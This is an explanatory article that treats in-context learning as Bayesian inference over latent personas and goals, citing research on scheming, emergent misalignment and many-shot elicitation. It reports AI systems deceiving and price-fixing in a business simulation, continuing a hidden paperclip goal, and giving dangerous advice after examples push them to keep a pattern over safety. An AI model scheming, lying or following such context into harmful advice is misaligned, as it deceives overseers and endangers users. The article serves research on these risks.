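# In-context learning as Bayesian inference over latent goals and personas

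## How a model with fixed weights can infer a hidden concept

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text in its context, with no change to its weights. One influential account describes it as Bayesian inference. Texts have hidden causes, such as a topic, a format or an author. A model that has learned this from its training data infers which cause probably lies behind the text so far and continues accordingly. Researchers first offered the account for small tasks, such as naming a person's nationality, and have since applied it to personas, the characters a model can speak as. Because characters have goals, the account may also explain which goals a deployed model ends up pursuing.

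A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights on a vast body of books, web pages, code and forum threads, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. During post-training, developers adjust the weights further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing the replies they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish this character from the "AI assistant", the whole system that people use.

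A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Two people who open a chat with the same model use the same weights, but one may get a patient tutor and the other a hard-boiled detective. The difference comes from the text in each conversation and from the activations, the temporary values the network computes as it processes that text.

In the standard example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, receives the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and puts the most probability on "Polish". Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, and ordinary prose rarely lists unrelated people this way.

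### Documents with a hidden cause

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models the writing of a document in two steps. First, a latent concept θ is drawn from a distribution p(θ), and then the document's tokens are generated according to that concept. The concept covers whatever stays constant through the document, such as the tendency of a short encyclopedia biography to go from name to nationality to occupation. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the previous one and produces a token. The value of θ sets the probabilities of moving between states.

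A network that predicts such documents well has to use the early sentences to work out which concept it is dealing with, because the concept governs the later ones. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. The rule enters because it gives the lowest achievable prediction error when a prior generates the training tasks, as *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) puts it in summarising this line of theory. For an ideal predictor, then,

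$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The prediction is an average of the next-token probabilities under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. If a prompt makes "people and their nationalities" 90% probable and "people and their occupations" 10% probable, the probability of "Polish" is 0.9 times its probability under the nationality concept plus 0.1 times its small probability under the occupation concept.

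The *prior* is the probability of a concept before accounting for the prompt. The *likelihood* is how probable the prompt would be if that concept had produced it. The *posterior*, p(concept | prompt), is the probability of the concept after accounting for the prompt, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

A model could also use only the most probable concept. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) calls this model selection, as opposed to model averaging. Under averaging, the model's behaviour changes gradually as evidence comes in, whereas under selection it changes abruptly when a different concept becomes the most probable.

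### Why examples settle the matter

Suppose the prompt contains n examples, all generated from one concept θ*. For any rival concept θ, Xie and colleagues write the likelihood of the prompt under θ divided by its likelihood under θ* as exp(n · r_n(θ)), where r_n(θ) is the logarithm of this ratio divided by n. If r_n(θ) settles at a negative number, the ratio shrinks exponentially as n grows. For θ* itself, the ratio is always 1. With enough examples, every term in the average except the one for θ* approaches zero, so the model in effect selects the right concept without a separate selection step.

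The difficulty is that a prompt is a strange document. A biography that has just said "German" does not usually go on to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept, θ* included, and textbook theorems about posteriors concentrating do not cover the case. Xie and colleagues treat the joins as noise and ask when the signal outweighs it. Their *distinguishability condition* requires, for every rival θ,

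$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. Each term on the left is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far, on average, θ's prediction for the j-th token is from the prompt's true distribution. The right-hand side bounds the error caused by starting each example abruptly and by the separators between examples. If the condition holds, the model's top prediction becomes the best one possible as the number of examples goes to infinity.

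Longer examples add terms to the left side of the condition and nothing to the right. Every part of an example is therefore evidence, including the question and the layout, and the pairing of questions with correct answers is only one source of it. In a plain-language account of the theory, Stanford AI Lab uses this to explain why models often still do well when an experimenter replaces the example answers with random ones. If a rival concept is too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, it adds little error because it makes similar predictions. Under some further assumptions, the excess error in that case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

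The theorem describes an ideal predictor of an artificial language. It assumes that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly, that θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data, and that no separator strongly favours one concept over another.

### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues then built such a language and trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, on it. Their dataset, GINC, draws equally on five concepts and has 1,000 training documents, about ten million tokens in total, with a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 meaningless symbols. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

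Both kinds of network learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Two ablations suggest that the hidden concepts caused this. A transformer trained on a single concept did not improve with examples, and neither did one trained on random transitions, although its training data contained every pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a concept outside the five.

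The effects of scale are less clear than usually described. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers scored 60%, 81% and 85%. The two larger ones had the same loss on held-out text, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on prediction. However, the intervals around those two scores overlap, and with the largest vocabulary both networks scored 98%. The LSTM is better evidence that models with similar loss can differ at in-context learning. It scored 96%, and its loss on held-out text was about the same as the 12-layer transformer's (1.35 against 1.33).

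Xie and colleagues tested all 24 orderings of each of ten sets of four examples, and found that accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same set. A calculation that simply added up the evidence from independent examples would give the same result in any order. Either the awkward transitions between examples lowered accuracy, or the small transformer only approximated the calculation.

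These results are dated, and the largest of these transformers had only 115 million parameters. The failure on unseen concepts does not carry over to bigger models, since GPT-3 could already learn an arbitrary mapping from sports to animals. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found two modes in small transformers that they trained from scratch. One retrieves a known task by Bayesian weighting, while the other works out a new task from statistics of the context and takes over as the training tasks become more diverse. How closely full-sized models follow Bayes' rule is an empirical question, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that good average prediction does not answer it.

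### Bayes' rule as addition

The exponential in Xie and colleagues' proof is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. Compare two hypotheses, A and B, about what is producing a text. The odds of A against B are the ratio of their probabilities, and if the observations x₁ to xₙ are independent once the hypothesis is given, then

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid A)}{P(x_i\mid B)}$$

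The posterior log odds are the prior log odds plus one term per observation. Each term is positive if the observation is more likely under A than under B, and negative if it is less likely.

Suppose the only candidates are the usual helpful Assistant and a surly character. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the surly character, and each line of the conversation is three times as likely under it. The base-10 log odds in its favor start at −3, and each line adds 0.477. They reach −0.14 after six lines and +0.34 after seven, so the surly character becomes more likely than the Assistant at the seventh line.

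| Observations | Odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 81 : 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 729 : 1,000 | 42.2% |
| 7 | 2,187 : 1,000 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 6,561 : 1,000 | 86.8% |
| 10 | 59,049 : 1,000 | 98.3% |

The log odds rise at a constant rate but the probability does not, so someone watching only the model's behaviour would notice little over the first four lines and a near-complete change of character over the next four.

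The prior is counted only once, while each new line can add evidence. If the odds against the surly character had started at a million to one instead of a thousand to one, it would have needed thirteen lines instead of seven. This calculation holds only if the lines are independent and favour A. Ten lines that repeat one complaint provide much less evidence than ten separate signs of bad temper. If A and B would produce a line with equal probability, its term is zero, so even a thousand such lines would leave the odds unchanged.

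### From a task to a persona with goals

The hidden cause in the formula doesn't have to be a task. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats it as the author of the text. An agent with beliefs and desires is drawn from a population, which serves as the prior. The agent forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. A model trained only on the text never sees the agents, but tracking them helps it predict text, just as tracking concepts helped Xie and colleagues' networks, because the author's beliefs at the start of a document help predict the end.

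Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and no byline. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles, and it generated articles in nearly the same proportions. Of these, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. After five propositions, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the network's output fitted that kind. The network as a whole did not represent one consistent set of beliefs, but it could generate text that fitted an author with consistent beliefs.

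In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) applied Xie and colleagues' equation to personas, averaging over characters instead of concepts. To bring out a given persona, they used the likelihood ratio to choose three example statements, picking those whose probability rose most from the original model to a copy fine-tuned on that persona. With these examples, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, answered in character 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% with three random examples and 65.5% with none.

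A *persona* is a character the model can simulate, with traits, beliefs and goals. It is one kind of latent concept. The *persona prior* is the weight a trained model gives each persona before any evidence from the current context is taken into account. A *goal* is an outcome that a persona's plans serve. This definition fits Andreas's notion of a desire as a ranking of possible futures. It also fits *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which defines goal-directedness as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.

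Treating the hidden concept as a persona with goals, rather than a task, requires assumptions that the nationality example didn't need. The model must be able to represent the persona or assemble it from familiar parts. The persona must also stay consistent long enough for evidence about it to accumulate, but much real text has several authors, or none in any useful sense (Andreas concedes that the story of one agent with one intention is a simplification). Finally, the persona's goal must affect the text. A taste for sarcasm, which shows in every line, is easier to infer than an ambition the character keeps to itself, which may not show at all.

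Two further assumptions concern deployed systems. The first is that predicting what a character would do amounts to doing it. This is close to literally true when software executes a model's output as commands, provided that the inferred goal drives the output and is more than a label an observer could assign. Andreas claims this only for some contexts, and only for approximate and partial goals. The second assumption is that the Bayesian account still holds after post-training. Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns a pure predictor of text, whereas post-training adjusts a model's weights to produce replies that somebody preferred. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model holds that post-training mostly refines one character and leaves the prediction mechanism in place.

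A model's own output also becomes part of its context, which creates a feedback loop. Andreas observes that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs and acquires one, partly by chance, as it samples tokens. If an early sentence happens to be surly, it becomes evidence for the surly character when the model generates the next one.

### Scheming, and two priors over goals

Safety researchers worry most about goals that would leave few traces. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, as part of a plan, while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly defines it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Carlsmith uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer understands how developers are training it and performs well in training specifically so that it, or other AIs,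 can gain power later.

A competent schemer writes what an honest assistant would write on nearly every occasion, so nearly every term in the log-odds sum is close to zero, and ordinary conversation hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. The posterior odds therefore depend heavily on the prior, a word the literature uses for two different things.

Carlsmith's counting argument is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and so perform well in training, while only a few specific goals would lead it to perform well honestly. Other things equal, training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer. The simplicity argument adds that, because so many goals would lead to scheming, training can settle on one that is simpler to specify. Both are claims about the *training prior*, the tendency of a training process to reach some weight settings rather than others that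 fit the training data equally well. This tendency affects which single set of weights training produces before the model is deployed.

The model's fixed weights encode a prior over many personas, and each new conversation starts from that prior. A model can assign a small probability to a scheming character, as it does to Iago, even if its weights encode no scheme of the model's own.

GINC shows that the training prior, which concerns the networks training favours, is distinct from the persona prior, which concerns the concepts or characters a trained network expects. The LSTM and the 12-layer transformer learned from the same documents, with the same five concepts in equal shares, and predicted new text about equally well, but their in-context accuracy differed by some fifteen points. The frequency of each concept could not explain that gap, which came from differences in architecture and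 training. Conversely, someone who knew only that training favours simple networks could not say which of the five concepts a network expects at the start of a document, since that depends on the documents. The training prior does help to shape the persona prior, because the weights it favours encode the persona prior. But even if training favours simple goals, it takes further premises to conclude that a trained model expects characters with simple goals.

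Suppose a deployed model reads a long context and begins to act, over many steps, as if it had a goal that nobody gave it. The context may have raised the probability the model assigns to a persona with that goal. The model may also be extending a pattern or playing a part, without a goal driving its behavior. Or the goal may have come not from a persona but from drives instilled by post-training, the model's own reasoning during the task, or notes it kept from earlier sessions.

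## The view that context selects a persona and its goals

One answer is that such a goal belongs to a character. The context makes some character more probable, and the model writes what that character would write, which reflects the character's goals as well as its voice. Marks and colleagues stated this idea most fully in February 2026, under the name "persona selection model".

This view holds that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. To predict the system's behavior, one should therefore ask what the Assistant would do, as the trained model understands that character. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, adds that these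 refinements stay roughly within the space of personas learned in pretraining.

### Training episodes as evidence

The formal version treats post-training as Bayesian updating. Pretraining leaves a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant: it may be helpful, rude or manipulative. A training episode pairs an input x with a reply y. It raises the weight of every hypothesis under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a particular conversation can shift it further. For two versions of the Assistant, A and B, with D for the training episodes and c for the context, the log odds are

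$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D,c)}{P(B\mid D,c)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}}_{\text{pretraining}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\frac{P(y\mid x,A)}{P(y\mid x,B)}}_{\text{post-training}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c\mid A)}{P(c\mid B)}}_{\text{context}}$$

The pretraining and post-training terms together make up the persona prior. Once the model is in use, only the context term can change.

Fine-tuning a model to insert security holes into code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects, an example of emergent misalignment. The same code no longer has this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The post-training term accounts for this difference. Marks and colleagues explain that the evidence is the reply together with the request. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a conscientious one to write security holes that nobody asked for, whereas either might write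 them on request.

Taken literally, the equation expresses a stricter thesis, that a fine-tuned model is roughly the pretrained predictor with updated probabilities for who is writing. Marks and colleagues call this "fine-tuning = conditioning" and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Small models, for instance, appear to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. The persona selection model allows for new abilities, as long as the network represents them as abilities of the Assistant. For example, a model can learn that the Assistant knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, even though no character in the pretraining data knew it.

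Marks and colleagues expect personas to survive post-training partly because reusing them is the simpler way to fit the data. A base model can already simulate agents with all sorts of goals, and post-training data consist almost entirely of dialogues in which a knowledgeable, decent person could have written the Assistant's lines. Adapting that existing machinery is therefore easier than building a new kind of agency. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. This is some evidence of reuse, though it cannot show that post-training added nothing. Marks and colleagues also expect much larger post-training runs to increase the scope for agency that belongs to no persona, and they do not settle how much of a system's behaviour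 the Assistant explains.

### Where the idea came from

Marks and colleagues do not claim that these ideas are original. They draw on Andreas, who discusses the toy encyclopedia and a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews, respectively.

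The pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the simulator (the network) from the simulacra (the characters it produces). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this distinction to chatbots. They argue that a chatbot maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and refines it as the conversation goes on, without ever committing to one character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that final reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. (A chatbot that writes the object down in a hidden monologue does commit, because the note becomes part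 of its context.) On this account the network has no goals of its own, but a character can behave as if it had them. The difference matters less once the system can act in the world, for example by sending email.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) described prompting as conditioning, in which the model infers which hidden state of the world would most probably have produced the text in the prompt. They think this state has to include more than the author, since what people write depends on their surroundings. They considered it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, is another way of conditioning the same predictor, and called this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis".

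They saw two ways it could fail. First, training for helpfulness might keep only a simulated helper's machinery for pursuing goals and use that machinery directly. Second, training has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it as input. If the right sort of helpful agent takes a great deal of information to specify, training might favour an agent with a simple goal of its own that works out what will earn reward.

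### What counts as evidence in use

If the account is right, the probability that a deployed model acts on a given goal is

$$p(\text{goal}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{z}p(\text{goal}\mid z,\text{context})\;p(z\mid\text{context})$$

where z ranges over personas. A context can therefore change the goal in two ways. It can give the current persona a new task, as when a user asks the Assistant to book a flight, or it can shift weight to a persona with different aims. These can be hard to tell apart. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Perhaps the Assistant took its instructions very seriously, or perhaps the setting made a ruthless trader more probable. The behaviour fits both.

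A model can give its character a goal that the context doesn't state. In another of their examples, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, implying that it had a secret goal. The model continued the reasoning by describing the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user a harmless answer. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model most likely learned to associate this goal with such a character in pretraining.

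A deployed agent's context may include a developer's instructions, records of earlier tasks, retrieved web pages, users' messages and the model's own replies. On this view, all of it is evidence about who is speaking and what that character wants, but some of it is much stronger evidence than the rest. A record showing that the Assistant cut corners last week is direct evidence about the Assistant. A web page by an angry stranger is mostly evidence about the stranger, and it changes the inference about the Assistant only to the extent that such pages appear more often around one kind of assistant than another.

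Even a direct instruction is only evidence about the character the model should portray. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can condition on observations but not on facts. A developer can include a sentence describing the Assistant as honest, but that doesn't make the character honest. The model still has to estimate what kind of character tends to follow such a sentence.

Weak evidence can outweigh an instruction if there is enough of it. Suppose an instruction favours a careful character by 3 nats (units of natural log odds), which multiplies the odds by about 20. Forty log entries that each favour a careless character by 0.1 nats add up to 4 nats if they are independent, which outweighs the instruction.

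Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a long series of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with the next one. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Less contrived conversations can also draw a model away from its default persona. According to *The Assistant Axis*, this often happens when a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model to reflect on its own workings, which suggests that post-training ties models to that persona only loosely.

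### When a model reads its own output

A model's own words also count as evidence, so what it writes influences what it writes next. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, give a formal version of the theory that can be used to calculate the effect of this feedback loop. Their *latent posterior model* uses Xie and colleagues' average but replaces concepts with latent predictive models, each of which is a complete rule for continuing a text. It holds exactly only for an idealised transformer, with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation, trained on sequences whose hidden rules came from a fixed prior. *R$^2$A* (2026) writes the persona selection model as a similar integral, with one factor for which persona the model selects and another for how it acts out that persona.

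Suppose such an ideal predictor gives persona A the weight w. It draws the next token y with probability p(y), and Bayes' rule changes the weight to w · p_A(y)/p(y), where p_A(y) is the probability of that token under A. Averaged over the tokens it might draw, the new weight is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{w\,p_A(y)}{p(y)}=w\sum_y p_A(y)=w$$

On average, then, the model's own writing doesn't shift weight toward any persona. But in any single run the weight changes with each token, and if the personas keep writing differently, it ends up near 0 or 1. A surly character that starts with a weight of 0.05 ends up with nearly all the weight in about one long run in twenty, and almost none in the others. Baker and colleagues use this to estimate a small transformer's prior. They let it write thousands of sequences from an empty context and identify the rule each one settled into.

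If a deployed model steadily drifts in one direction as it writes, ideal updating on its own words therefore cannot be the cause. Possible causes are text from users or tools, a sampling method that favours the most probable tokens, or a departure from Bayes' rule.

Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether real models can recover a persona from very little of its output. Radmard first instructed a model to adopt either a well-behaved persona or one that gives dangerous advice in a single field, such as medicine, finance or sports. After the model had answered questions in that field, Radmard asked it nonsensical yes-or-no questions, on subjects like jellyfish and raincoats, and recorded the probability of each answer. Radmard kept the questions that best separated the two personas, then started a new conversation containing only those questions, each with the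 answer that one of the personas favoured. The control used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

In Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the answers from a dangerous persona raised the probability of dangerous advice compared with random answers. The effect also spread from one field to others. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably shifted every field, and financial advice hardly changed with any set of answers. The conversations differed only in their yes-or-no answers, each carrying at most one bit, so the meaning of the questions cannot explain the effect.

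This is good evidence that the inference is possible, but weaker evidence that it matters in ordinary use. Radmard chose questions that separated the personas well, much as Choi and Li chose their example statements, and measured the probability of prewritten answers rather than the advice the models would give. Mistral's yes-or-no answers also had the opposite effect on the later conversation when Radmard removed the persona instruction but left the dangerous advice in place. Radmard suggests that the unexplained bad advice may have put the model into a "defensive" persona. That could be right, but if persona inference can explain a shift in either direction, it needs an independent way to identify the persona.

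Errors in the context can also lower a model's performance. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found drops of 10–20% when the context contained failed attempts. Performance fell even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without wrong answers in their earlier turns. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten, so its initial confidence no longer helped it answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected, with a correlation of 0.73 after two wrong answers.

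A persona account could explain these results, since a solver who keeps failing is probably a bad solver. But Cheng and colleagues also found that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure, which copying would predict but inferring a generally careless character would not.

### How much text it takes to shift the mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about how much text is enough to bring out a rare kind of behaviour. They write the probability that a model assigns to a text s as a mixture,

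$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight on the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. After the model reads s, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved component odds of

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

How fast these odds can grow depends on how differently the two components write. Wolf and colleagues call P₋ *β-distinguishable* from P₊ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋,

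$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]>\beta$$

Each new sentence from the ill-behaved component provides, on average, more than β nats of evidence for that component, however much of its text the model has already read. Each sentence therefore multiplies the component's odds by roughly e^β or more. These odds start near α to 1, so they are about even after log(1/α)/β sentences.

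The theorem adds a margin. Suppose every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. Then there is a text that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The same calculation applies to the surly character from the earlier example. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against it make log(1/α) about 6.9, and each line that is three times as likely under it adds 1.1 nats. Dividing 6.9 by 1.1 gives 6.3, so the character became more probable than the Assistant at the seventh line.

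Making the bad component rarer adds only limited protection, because the evidence required grows logarithmically as α shrinks. Cutting α a thousandfold adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is about 14 more sentences at 0.5 nats per sentence. The table gives the theorem's lengths for ε = 0.1.

| Starting weight α | β = 0.5 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 21.2 sentences | 2.1 | 0.5 |
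| One in a million | 35.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| One in a billion | 48.8 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) to be between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned on statements of bad behaviour. Llama 2 13B chat stopped behaving well after about three sentences of text from that copy, as their fitted values implied. These values of β are probably somewhat high for personas, because a fine-tuned copy also differs from the original in style and format, and the divergence includes those differences.

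Post-training may even make bad behaviour easier to elicit with a prompt. β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. Suppose training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raises β from 0.5 to 2.5. The odds then become even after about 6 sentences instead of 14.

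Early in a conversation, the model's own replies most probably come from the well-behaved component, so they count as evidence for it. A user needs extra text to cancel this evidence, and the amount grows with the length of the replies. With the values measured for one behaviour, the user needs about 1.5 more sentences for each sentence of reply, plus a smaller correction. A developer can increase the amount further by generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one. Choosing among n replies adds log(n)/β sentences, or about 9 for a hundred replies when β is 0.5 nats per sentence.

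### What the theorem assumes

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. If we split that distribution into two components, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate their weights after a prompt, but a split with the right properties may not exist.

The ill-behaved component must have some initial weight, which requires more than a small chance of each bad sentence. The component has to be a source of text that keeps behaving badly, on average, after every possible prompt. It also has to remain distinguishable at every length. If its sentences gradually become less informative, the required text gets longer and the logarithmic formula no longer applies.

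The theorem concerns suitable text drawn from the ill-behaved component, and ordinary contexts may contain nothing like it. Under a further assumption about how much the evidence varies, Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long texts from that component would elicit bad behaviour. The lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter text may be enough. The result also assumes fixed weights and a true behaviour score for every sentence. It guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, whereas pursuing a goal takes many sentences.

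In Baker and colleagues' model, the expected amount of any behaviour after a text is its average over all the latent predictors, weighted by the posterior. This doesn't require a split into two components or a component that always misbehaves. A text brings out a behaviour by moving the posterior towards predictors that show it. They tested this on transformers trained on artificial sequences with a known prior. Testing it on a deployed model would first require estimating that model's prior over personas.

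Wolf and colleagues' conditions fit an openly hostile character much better than a scheming one. A schemer that behaves well until it sees an opportunity does not score badly after every prompt, so the theorem does not cover it. Its ordinary sentences also give almost no evidence that it is a schemer, so β is close to zero and log(1/α)/β is very large.

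## The view that models follow the pattern or play a part

Much of this behaviour has a simpler explanation. Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions. A prompt full of reckless answers sets a pattern and also resembles a request for more. A model that adds another reckless answer may just be complying, just as it would add a rhyming answer if the others had all rhymed. In that case, its behaviour is not evidence of the Assistant's character or goals.

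This deflationary view has two versions. In the copying version, the model picks up features of the examples, such as their layout and their wrongness, without inferring a character. In the role-play version, the model does infer a character, but only because it infers that the user is asking for a performance. Copying should produce answers that stay close to the examples, whereas role-play can produce opinions on any topic.

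### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, measured how far the effect of bad examples spreads in 11 models from four families: Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen. Each prompt contained 16 examples of innocent questions with harmful answers, all from one field (medicine, finance or extreme sports). For instance, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the reply recommends cryptocurrency. The user's message presented the examples under alternating prompt and response headings, then ended with a new question and an empty response for the model to fill in.

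The new question came from a set of 48 open-ended questions, excluding any related to the field of the examples. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, separately for coherence and for alignment with human values. Afonin and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Two human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 93% of a sample of 136 answers, and where they disagreed, GPT-4o's rating was usually more lenient.

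Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time, and the other three Gemini models did so about 10% to 12.5% of the time. The rate was 6.4% for both Grok models and between 0.5% and 1.6% for Qwen3 Max and the two Kimi models. Two smaller Qwen models never gave a misaligned answer. When the prompts contained no examples, GPT-4o marked only one answer as misaligned, which was Gemini 3 Pro's unfriendly but legal advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn.

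Examples can cause misalignment without being harmful. Afonin and colleagues also used false answers that reflect common misconceptions, after removing any that could hurt someone. These caused misalignment in eight of the nine models they tried, with a rate of 24.2% in Gemini 3 Pro. Two false answers were enough to cause some misalignment in that model, and the rate generally rose as the number increased to 32. But it fell to 7.9% when only three quarters of the 16 examples were false.

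Larger models were no safer. In nine comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower rate in one. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 15.9% with reasoning and 12.8% without, and Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 4.5% with reasoning and 1.8% without, although the intervals overlap for both models.

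Simple copying can't account for all of this. After being given bad medical advice on topics such as crutches and chest pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro described human control of AI as an outdated belief. The kind of wrong answer also mattered, which it shouldn't have if the models had only picked up a rule such as "answer wrongly". Conspiracy theories gave Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 32.6%, while logical falsehoods, such as denying that all real numbers are real numbers, gave 3.1%. For Grok 4 the figures were 12.7% and zero. This difference tentatively favours an inferred character over a bare rule, because someone who repeats conspiracy theories is a recognisable type of person, unlike someone who denies tautologies. The evidence is only tentative because the categories have fuzzy boundaries.

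### Safety against context

Afonin and colleagues suggest, without mentioning characters, that training gives a model two objectives, to answer safely and to keep to the pattern in its context, and that the model sometimes follows the second when they conflict. They also considered whether bad examples change what a model perceives as harmful, but the models' written reasoning counts against this, since 67% of a sample of 264 reasoning traces mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one example, a user planned to try out scuba equipment in the ocean without taking a course. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the user was setting up a test and that safety warnings would break the pattern, and then answered that nothing bad would happen.

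If two objectives conflict, telling the model which to prioritize should change the outcome. Afonin and colleagues therefore added a short instruction at the start of the prompt, above the 16 false answers.

| Misaligned answers | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
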